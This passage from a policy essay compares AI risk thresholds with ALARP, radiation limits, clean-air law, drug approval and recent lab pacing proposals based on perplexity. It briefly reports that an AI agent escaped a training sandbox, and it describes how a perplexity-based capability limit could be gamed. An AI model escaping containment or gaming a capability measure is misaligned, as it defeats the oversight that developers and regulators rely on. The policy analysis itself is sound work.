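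Companies could also hand some of these decisions to a body that the whole industry pays for. American stockbrokers fund a private body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes rules, inspects its member firms, and can fine or expel them, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI equivalent could hire people who understand the technology, update its tests faster than a legislature could, and make every developer measure risk against the same baseline. Its standards might soon carry legal weight, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require companies to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus practices.

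Such a body would stop each company from judging itself, but companies would still be judging one another. They have a reason to catch a rival that cheats, so they could be good inspectors. They have much less reason to choose a strict limit, since all of them would have to obey it. Its strictness would depend partly on the voting rules. Suppose five members are willing to accept annual risks of catastrophe of at most 1, 2, 2, 5 and 10 in 10,000, and each votes against any limit stricter than its own. If every member has a veto, the limit will be 10 in 10,000. If a majority can decide, it could be as low as 2 in 10,000, but then the two members with the highest limits might leave.

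FINRA avoids that problem because the law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it. An AI body without a similar law would have the weakness Davies saw in the Seoul commitments. Large companies might also write standards that only they could afford to meet. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal AI company Luminance, told Computer Weekly that big developers "can't be expected to mark their own homework", and that smaller developers may find it harder to adapt to new rules.

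Seats for academics, civil society and the people most at risk would bring the body closer to the panels that experts favoured in the OECD and GovAI survey. But the companies would still fund it, and the outside members would need their own staff and access to the models to challenge what the companies told them. A government could provide both by charging developers a levy, as New York will to fund its new office.

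## Proposals to add a duty to reduce risk below the limit

Even if a regulator set the limit and tested every model itself, a developer whose model passed would have no further reason to make it safer. A second duty that applies below the limit could give developers that reason. The best-known version is ALARP, the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable".

### A collapsed mine roof

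The test behind ALARP comes from a lawsuit over a coal-mining accident. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board replied that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains.

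In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled for the widow and explained what those words meant. Lord Justice Asquith, quoted in SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, said they required less than everything physically possible. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused from acting only if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

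Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, this duty can require a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents, and the owner has to prove that the cost is excessive. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors to presume that an employer will adopt a safeguard. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

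In a later case, *Baker*, Lord Mance criticised the "gross disproportion" test as an unjustified addition to what Parliament had written, a criticism SHP also reports. The case concerned an older factory law, and HSE still applies the stricter test.

### What the duty would cost a developer

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the annual chance that a model causes a catastrophe. A developer estimates that its model's risk is 4 in 10,000, and a new safeguard would halve that. Let Δp be the reduction in annual risk, H the harm in money, and k the disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit a cost must reach before it counts as grossly disproportionate. The developer must adopt the safeguard if its annual cost is no more than

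k × Δp × H.

If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents an expected 0.0002 × $100 billion = $20 million of harm a year. With a factor of 10, the developer must adopt it if it costs up to $200 million a year. Under a limit alone, the developer would not have to adopt it at all, because the model's risk is already below the limit.

The factor of 10 is an assumption. HSE gives no number and says there is no simple formula, only that the disproportion can be greater when the risk is larger.

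The duty also ends once further reductions cost too much for the harm they prevent. Suppose the developer could keep halving the risk, at $60 million a year each time. The first halving is compulsory because its ceiling is $200 million. The second prevents half as much harm, so its ceiling is $100 million, and it is also compulsory. The third has a ceiling of $50 million, so the developer may decline it. By then the risk is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. If thirty developers each reduced their risk to this level, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 3%, assuming independent risks, compared with 26% if all thirty models were at the limit.

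All of this depends on the estimate of 4 in 10,000, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| True annual risk | Harm prevented by halving it | Most the developer must spend | What a bare limit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100,000 | $2 million a year | $20 million a year | Nothing |
| 4 in 10,000 | $20 million a year | $200 million a year | Nothing |
| 4 in 1,000 | $200 million a year | $2 billion a year | Stop, or cut the risk by three-quarters |

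A safeguard that costs $50 million a year is compulsory in the second and third cases but not in the first. In the third case the safeguard isn't enough, because halving the risk still leaves it at twice the limit.

If the developer thinks the three cases are equally likely, the safeguard prevents an average of $74 million of harm a year, and the ceiling rises to $740 million. The chance that the model is ten times as dangerous as it seems raises the average far more than the chance that it is ten times as safe lowers it. A developer that used only its middle estimate would therefore spend too little.

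### Radiation limits and the duty below them

Radiation protection has long combined limits with a duty to reduce risk below them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations influence law around the world, holds that any decision to change people's exposure should do more good than harm. Operators must then keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account, and must also keep each person's dose within set limits.

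The duty covers risks that the limit does not. A hospital could keep every technician under the dose limit by rotating twice as many through the same job, but the total dose would stay the same. ALARA also covers the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure, according to ICRP's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, so the hospital would have to consider a better shield.

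European law sets both a limit on radiation doses and a duty to reduce them below it. *System of Radiation Protection*, a chapter of the EU's radiation directive, applies the limit to the sum of a person's doses from planned exposures, so someone exposed to three sources can't receive the full limit from each. The Seoul thresholds include no such combined limit. The directive also ties the duty to current technical knowledge, so operators have to do more as methods improve, even if the limit stays the same.

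The United States is moving away from this arrangement. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the dose limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear power production, partly to supply AI data centres. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and that exposure standards would not change. In late August the commission was still preparing to abandon the rule (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

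The NRC would still regulate doses below the limit, through a "graded approach" that would require stricter protection as doses came closer to the maximum. It is also relying on its remaining standards and on industry practice, and Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors. If the commission goes ahead, researchers could compare workers' doses before and after the change, and with doses in countries that keep ALARA. This would be a rare direct test of the claim that operators let risk rise towards a limit when nothing makes them keep it lower.

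The proposal also shows that such duties are politically vulnerable. A government in a hurry to build reactors left the numerical limits unchanged and targeted the open-ended duty, which it could describe as unclear. AI developers racing one another would have the same complaint.

### Clean air and the permitted level of pollution

American air-pollution law once had almost the same gap that critics see in AI thresholds. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national standards for pollutants and each state wrote a plan to meet them. Time magazine described a resulting loophole that let a company move its plant to a state with cleaner air and pollute there up to the federal limits.

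The EPA had tried to prevent this reading by stating in one regulation that nobody should read the national standards as permission for "significant deterioration" of the air anywhere in the country. But under another regulation, states with clean air only had to keep pollution from exceeding the standard. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, told Congress that he thought he lacked the power to demand more. The Sierra Club and three other environmental groups sued him.

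In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), Judge John Pratt found that the two regulations contradicted each other. Congress had written that the Act's purpose was to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, and he took this to include air already cleaner than the standard. He held the second regulation invalid and temporarily barred the agency from approving state plans based on it. An appeals court agreed, and in 1973 the Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place (recounted by Judge J. Skelly Wright in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*).

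Defenders of AI thresholds say that a limit is only a minimum requirement and does not grant permission. The EPA put the same disclaimer in a regulation but still let states allow pollution up to the limit. The disclaimer had little effect until a court turned it into a duty to prevent clean air from becoming more polluted.

Even then, much depended on what counted as "significant" deterioration. The EPA sorted clean areas into classes, and in the loosest class pollution could still rise to the national standard. States chose most classifications. Managers of national parks and other federal land could change a state's choice only to a cleaner class, according to the EPA's announcement of the rules.

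A similar rule for AI would forbid a developer from releasing a model riskier than its last one, even if both were under the limit. If the old model's risk was 1 in 10,000 and the new one's was 4 in 10,000, the developer would have to add safeguards until the new model was as safe as the old one. The developer would only need to compare the two models, which is easier than estimating either one's risk from scratch.

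The analogy is limited, though, because nobody can measure a model's annual chance of catastrophe the way an inspector can measure the sulphur dioxide in a valley. More capable models also tend to be more dangerous unless safeguards improve at the same pace, so the rule could effectively ban progress in some areas. It would also reward past recklessness, because a company whose last model was dangerous would have a looser baseline.

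### A phrase that disappeared from the EU's Code

The EU's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, came close to adding a duty to reduce risk below the limit for frontier AI. Companies would have sorted each systemic risk into tiers, at least one of them unacceptable, and described safeguards for every tier. A company that had halted a model could have resumed only after showing that the model's risks were below the unacceptable level "and appropriately mitigated below that level". The same condition would have applied when a company released a model in stages, for example to vetted users first.

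This duty was weaker than ALARP. The draft didn't define "appropriately", mention gross disproportion or require the company to prove that a further safeguard would cost too much. The drafters wrote that the best safeguards don't always reduce every risk as far as possible, and they encouraged companies to consider the benefits that a safeguard would sacrifice. Still, under the draft, a model could be below the limit and not be ready for release.

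The final Code no longer includes that phrase. Companies decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is "acceptable", and may proceed only if it is. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's site, the full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses them, determines whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The fourth step doesn't apply to a risk that the company has found acceptable. The change of wording matters because, under the second draft, a risk could be neither unacceptable nor good enough.

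The final Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that users defeat. But a margin only lowers the limit. If a company halves its limit from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000, a model with a risk of 4 in 10,000 still passes, and the company doesn't have to reduce the risk further.

Other parts of the Code suggest a duty to reduce risk below the limit. Companies must keep assessing risks and adding safeguards throughout a model's life, and must describe what each tier requires. The first recital states that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Act itself requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", with no exception for acceptable ones. The European Commission could therefore argue that a company must use a cheap and effective safeguard even when its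 model is under the limit. But a recital only guides interpretation, and a company could reply that it had followed every step of the Code. The drafters could have settled the matter by keeping the phrase from the second draft.

### As far as possible, or as far as is reasonable

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed a duty that sounded stricter than ALARP, though for a different group of AI systems. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, would have had to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this wording would have been unworkable and might have made developers less honest.

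Their evidence comes from medical devices. European law already required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, and in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated this as equivalent to ALARP. The revised standard left no "room for economic considerations". Certification bodies then complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs, but in a separate document. Since a company can always add one more safeguard, a rule that forbids it to consider cost will tend to make it hide that it does.

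Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that, in practice, manufacturers demonstrated that they had done everything possible by showing that they had followed the "state of the art", which in the device industry seems to mean current good practice. The two researchers feared the same would happen in AI, where large companies lead that practice. In January 2023 Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, which they regarded as a purely commercial move to keep up with OpenAI. If the leading companies all loosen their standards, a duty to follow the state of the art becomes less strict too.

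Fraser and Bello y Villarino would instead use the reasonableness standard from negligence law. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but hardly anyone wants it. They suggest ALARP as a compromise. It lets a developer consider cost, but favours taking a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In some versions, the disproportion needed to justify omitting a precaution rises steeply with the risk. They think this suits AI, because its dangers are unlikely but very grave.

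Proponents of a duty to reduce risk below the limit don't think reducing a risk is always enough. A system might remain intolerably dangerous for the benefit it offers even after its developer has done everything practicable, and then it shouldn't be used. Keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) therefore complements an upper limit but can't replace it.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", a phrase that came from the European Parliament, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It is still debatable how much weight developers may give to the cost of reducing risk. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP to interpret acceptable residual risk, so that developers' duties depend on how severe and how uncertain a risk is.

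### Applying ALARP to frontier models

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that established risk management methods have had only limited use in frontier AI. Work on ALARP is at an early stage. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies ALARP to complex models in safety-critical engineering. An engineer would compare the expected harm from a model's errors or misuse with the benefits of using it, and with the alternatives. The paper warns against both excessive optimism and excessive pessimism, which can block useful technology.

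Its short definition of ALARP requires reducing risk until further reduction would be "disproportionate to benefits gained", without the word "gross". If a law on frontier AI also left out that word, and the factor were therefore 1 instead of 10, the most that the developer in the worked example must spend would fall from $200 million to $20 million.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers ALARP as part of a safety case. It starts from the problem that human extinction seems infinitely severe, so no assessment could ever approve a model with even a negligible chance of causing it. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem because a developer might deploy a system once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

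This calculation does little to limit the duty to spend on preventing extinction. If H is infinite, no cost is disproportionate. Even a finite H sets a very high ceiling. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the annual chance of extinction by one in a billion would prevent an expected $80 million of harm, so a disproportion factor of 10 would make it compulsory at up to $800 million a year. No test can detect so small a change in risk. For extinction, ALARP therefore tends to become either a demand for everything possible or a guess. It works better for large but bounded disasters, such as a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, and leaves the hardest cases to a limit or a ban.

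### Working without good estimates

The most practical objection to ALARP is that it requires estimates that are barely available. A developer has to know how much risk its model poses, how much of that risk a safeguard would remove, and how bad the harm would be. A threshold also requires an estimate, but only to determine whether the model falls above or below it.

For cheap safeguards, a developer can often avoid the problem by calculating the lowest risk at which the safeguard would be compulsory. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and tests show that it blocks half of all dangerous attempts. With harm of $100 billion and a factor of 10, the filter is compulsory if the annual risk is at least 1 in 500,000. The developer doesn't need to know whether the risk is 4 in 10,000 or 4 in 100,000, because the filter is compulsory in both cases.

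That doesn't work for expensive safeguards. Suppose halving the risk means delaying the model, at a cost of $500 million a year. The delay is then compulsory only if the risk is at least 1 in 1,000. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the risk is that high, and developers will most want to contest decisions about expensive safeguards.

Since the developer bears the burden of proof, uncertainty should count against the developer. A mine owner who had no idea how likely a roof was to fall couldn't have proved that supports were grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a regulator took the same view of AI, poor risk estimates would lead to more safeguards, which would give developers a reason to improve their estimates.

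### Putting a price on harm

Under ALARP, someone also has to put a value on deaths and weigh it against a company's expenses. Beck objected to officials debating how much poison to allow, and would presumably have objected to this too. Most of the people exposed to the danger are not the ones who save money when a precaution is skipped. Some harms, such as the loss of democratic government, can't sensibly be given a monetary value.

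These are real problems with the method, but a limit alone has them too. Whoever chose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000 weighed lives against benefits, perhaps without writing down the reasoning. Below the limit, the developer then treats any further reduction in risk as worth nothing. ALARP at least gives further reductions a positive value and weights the comparison towards safety. HSE's inspectors don't usually have to calculate that value, since they rely on numbers mainly for high hazards and novel situations.

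Safeguards can also harm people, and a rule based only on risk reduction would not account for this. A filter that refuses every question about viruses might stop a terrorist, but it would also block vaccine researchers. The final EU Code encourages developers to look for safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical work. Until such safeguards are available, deciding whether to accept a crude filter means weighing the lives an attack could take against those that could be lost because medical research was held back.

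### When the developer does the sums

In the worked example, the developer can avoid most of its duty without lying. It might argue that the risk is half as large as critics think, that a catastrophe would do $50 billion of damage rather than $100 billion, and that 3 is a more reasonable factor than 10. Together, these claims reduce the maximum it must spend from $200 million a year to $15 million. Each claim is defensible, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

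Existing frameworks give little reason for confidence in a duty to reduce risk below the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one developer that promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, terms the review calls "vague and discretionary". The same framework has no criteria for accepting risk from misaligned models. A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" would give such a company another phrase to interpret.

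Fraser and Bello y Villarino regard this as a strong objection because developers save money when they resolve doubts in their own favour. They think regulators should guide these judgements and that the people affected should have a say, with funding for civil society groups to take part. A regulator could go further and publish the values of H and k itself. The developer could then argue only about the risk and the effect of the safeguard, and outsiders can test some of its claims about these.

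Fixing the method in advance would also help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies following the EU's Code must define their acceptable level of risk beforehand, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular release. A regulator could apply the same rule to the disproportion factor.

### Tying the duty to the best available practice

A regulator can avoid much of the calculation by requiring developers to match the best safeguards already in use. American law takes this approach to air pollution. Since 1977, large new plants in clean areas have had to install the "best available control technology", even where the air is well within the national standard.

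Similarly, HSE says that in the great majority of cases inspectors decide whether a risk is ALARP by looking at recognised good practice. An employer who wants to do something different must show that it works at least as well. If one AI developer proved that it could block almost all requests for help with nerve agents at modest cost, a regulator could recognise the method and expect other developers to match it, without anyone having to agree on the annual chance of a chemical attack.

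The regulator must decide which practices count as good practice, because otherwise the industry would set the standard by its own behaviour, which was Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry about Google. HSE warns its staff that a high standard isn't compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it, and an employer may relax its own stricter standard to the recognised level. Good practice can also be inadequate for a new danger, so HSE treats it as a starting point. Where a technology is new, the employer should follow the good practice that applies, then ask what more it could do and presume that it will take those further measures.

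Timing is harder to fix, because for an open-weight model the duty would have to take effect before release. The National Coal Board had to justify its decision about the roof only after the roof had fallen on Edwards, but it could still shore up the rest of the mine. HSE accepts that upgrading old equipment to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, although an owner can often improve it in part. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't make even partial improvements to the copies, because it can't reach them.

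## Proposals to forbid development until safety is shown

An open-weight model has to be proven safe before release. Some researchers and campaigners would also require proof of safety first for frontier AI in general. They think thresholds set the wrong default, because development continues until somebody shows that a model is too dangerous. They would instead require prior approval, so that development waits until the developer has satisfied an outside authority that the model is safe.

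### One test, two decisions

The two rules agree when the evidence is clear. But suppose a limit forbids any model that raises the share of novices who can complete a set of weapons-planning tasks by more than 5 percentage points. A developer gives 100 novices the model and another 100 only the internet. Fourteen in the first group succeed and ten in the second, a difference of 4 points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the model could be harmless or well over the limit.

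| Increase in novices' success (95% interval) | Rule: stop on proof of danger | Rule: proceed on proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 points | Proceed | Proceed |
| −5 to 13 points | Proceed | Wait |
| 8 to 14 points | Stop | Stop |

The rules also encourage trials of different sizes. A developer that only has to stop on proof of danger benefits from a small trial, but one that has to prove safety needs a larger trial. If 10% of each group succeeded, about 280 people per group would bring the top of the interval down to the limit. If the increase stayed at 4 points, the developer would need about 8,100 people per group and might find it cheaper to make the model safer.

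The Seoul commitments fall between the two rules. The words "only if they assess" put some of the burden on companies to show safety, but the companies didn't say how sure they would have to be. A company could release the model based on the middle estimate of 4 points.

How sure a developer ought to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the chance that the model is over the limit, H the loss from releasing it if it is, and D the loss from holding it back if it isn't. Waiting is better if

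q × H > (1 − q) × D.

If the loss from going ahead with a model that exceeds the limit is 99 times the loss from holding back one that is within it, the developer should wait unless it is at least 99% sure that the model is within the limit. If the two losses are equal, 50% is enough. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for harms that are very large or impossible to undo.

### Affirmative safety

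*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI should have to make a "proactive case" that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would be partly technical and partly about the company, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

A safety case typically starts with one claim and breaks it into smaller ones. A developer might claim that releasing its model won't push the risk of a biological attack over the limit, because the model refuses dangerous requests, attackers can't get around the refusals, and thieves can't steal the weights. If the argument needs all three claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, they can be only about 86% sure of the whole argument (0.95³), assuming the doubts are independent. That is well below 99%, but the developer can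 use the breakdown to see where it needs better evidence.

Raman and colleagues combine this burden of proof with thresholds. They recommend an affirmative safety approach to encourage compliance, and would err on the side of safety when data are limited. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. With estimates that uncertain, development would be forbidden if safety must be shown first, but allowed if it can proceed until the risk is shown to be intolerable.

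Thresholds and prior approval are compatible. The threshold sets how much risk is too much, and the burden of proof determines what happens when nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it. But if developers have to make a case only about risks the regulator has listed, other dangers may escape scrutiny, as untested compounds did under Beck's pesticide decree.

OpenAI now accepts part of this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A strict approver could reasonably refuse permission to a company that admitted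 this.

### The comparison with medicines

American drug law has used both permission and prohibition as the default. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could generally start selling it after 60 days if the agency didn't object. Since 1962, the manufacturer has also had to show that the drug works, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

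Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Unless developers also had to wait for the government's decision before deploying, this would be closer to the 1938 law than to the present one.

Current drug law restricts research less than sales. A company can usually begin testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Advocates of prior approval for AI often want it to cover development too, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

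Evidence of safety is also harder to produce for AI. In a drug trial, researchers can count side effects among thousands of patients who take one compound for one disease. A general-purpose model has no single use, and researchers cannot run a trial of a catastrophe. The FDA also does not require drugs to be harmless. It approves highly toxic cancer drugs because they can save patients who would otherwise die. An AI regulator that copied the FDA would have to weigh a model's benefits, which are not part of a limit based on risk alone.

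### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some people want a ban on the most capable systems instead of a review of each one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both of the following:

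- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute says more than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% of respondents agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo.

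The words "not lifted before" make both conditions necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, so governments could keep it even after both are met. A safety case alone can't satisfy the second condition, because the public could still refuse a system that every expert agreed was safe. This fits HSE's view that people who bear a risk should help decide whether to tolerate it.

The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how broad it must be. A government would also struggle to enforce the ban as written, because nobody knows beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. It would have to stop developers at some measurable level below superintelligence, which would be another threshold. The Statement also doesn't specify what should happen to systems below superintelligence. In its press release, the institute says that AI tools could help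 people flourish, which some readers may take as approval of those tools, but it also criticises companies for working without guardrails or oversight.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

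They favour perplexity as a measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

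OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure about a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main current methods of auditing models to work less well. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

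A limit on general capability might therefore hold back a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has listed.

The proposal still isn't a system of prior approval, because it gives no one the power to approve development. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

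### Stopping development or scheduling it

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". This is too harsh, but OpenAI does seem to expect to pass the limits. Altman said the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

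Altman and Brockman, however, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they mean this, they must be willing to wait indefinitely at a limit. Suppose developers agree to wait for a better way of monitoring models, and nobody has found one after two years. If they then switch to an easier milestone instead of waiting, the limit has only delayed further development, not stopped it. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model to improve future ones, which Landymore also reports, is closer to a pure delay because it ends after a set time.

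Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but thinks basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss measures only the first stage of training, so it misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, including how to solve science problems and write code.

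OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them alike. Lorica also summarises two of Anthropic's worries about such a limit: that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

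In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this build-up of unused progress an "overhang". Suppose capability normally rises by one unit a month, and a cap holds it still for a year while research continues. If the cap is then lifted and developers return to the old trend within three months, capability would rise by 15 units in those three months, five times the usual pace. People would have the least time to check safeguards during this rapid rise, when they would need it most.

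Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates. A delay that creates an overhang is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and developers might lift the limits slowly or never. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict improvements in training methods as well, so that less unused progress builds up.

### What an approval permits

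The objection that thresholds give permission applies more strongly to prior approval, because a regulator that approves a model has officially permitted it. The developer can advertise the approval and may try to use it in court.

The law can limit that effect. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient's claim against a drug company stand even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the same principle for AI. He writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A regulator could also approve a model only for stated uses and withdraw the approval if new evidence appeared, although withdrawal would achieve little for an open-weight model.

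### Whether regulators could judge the evidence

An approver needs enough expertise to spot a bad safety case. Even a single number like perplexity is easy to distort. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any capability limit based on perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might have to read the training algorithms and data to find subtler ones.

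Honest differences between companies also make perplexity scores hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

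More access doesn't always resolve uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had a high level of access, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. An approver in METR's position would have to refuse approval or lower the standard of proof. Outsiders couldn't have checked the decision, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

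A general pause requires less judgement because nobody has to decide whether a particular model is safe. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those companies use internally. It argues that the US government could require companies to slow down with little setup time, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

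### Who pays for the delay

Waiting delays a model's benefits even if the approver makes no mistakes. OpenAI credits AI with helping to find treatments for diseases and to defend against cyber threats, and a later model might do more. Regulators may also give these losses too little weight. A patient harmed by a drug that the FDA approved can complain to Congress, but few patients who die before a drug is approved know that it would have saved them. In the formula above, such a regulator underestimates D and waits too often. People lose less from a delay if they can keep using existing models in the meantime.

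Requiring approval could also favour large companies. If a safety case costs $30 million, a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $60 million spends half. A cap on capability may have the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while smaller rivals catch up.

Governments could exempt smaller developers by requiring approval only for the most capable systems. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who was then their colleague, argued for something like this in 2023, when they warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as The Decoder reported. But developers below the bar would then be as free as they are under a threshold.

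## How developers have behaved near and below their thresholds

If companies treat thresholds as permission, as critics say, we would expect them to let risk rise to the threshold, interpret borderline results in their own favour, and move the threshold when a model reaches it. If defenders are right, we would expect companies to add safeguards before they have to and hold back some models that no threshold forbids.

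A company that stops a model for crossing a threshold has only kept its word. If it stops a model that is below every threshold, it can't be treating the thresholds as permission, but some standard other than the thresholds led to that decision. So the reason for each decision matters as much as the decision itself.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each a set of safeguards. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 although it had not established that the model had passed the threshold.

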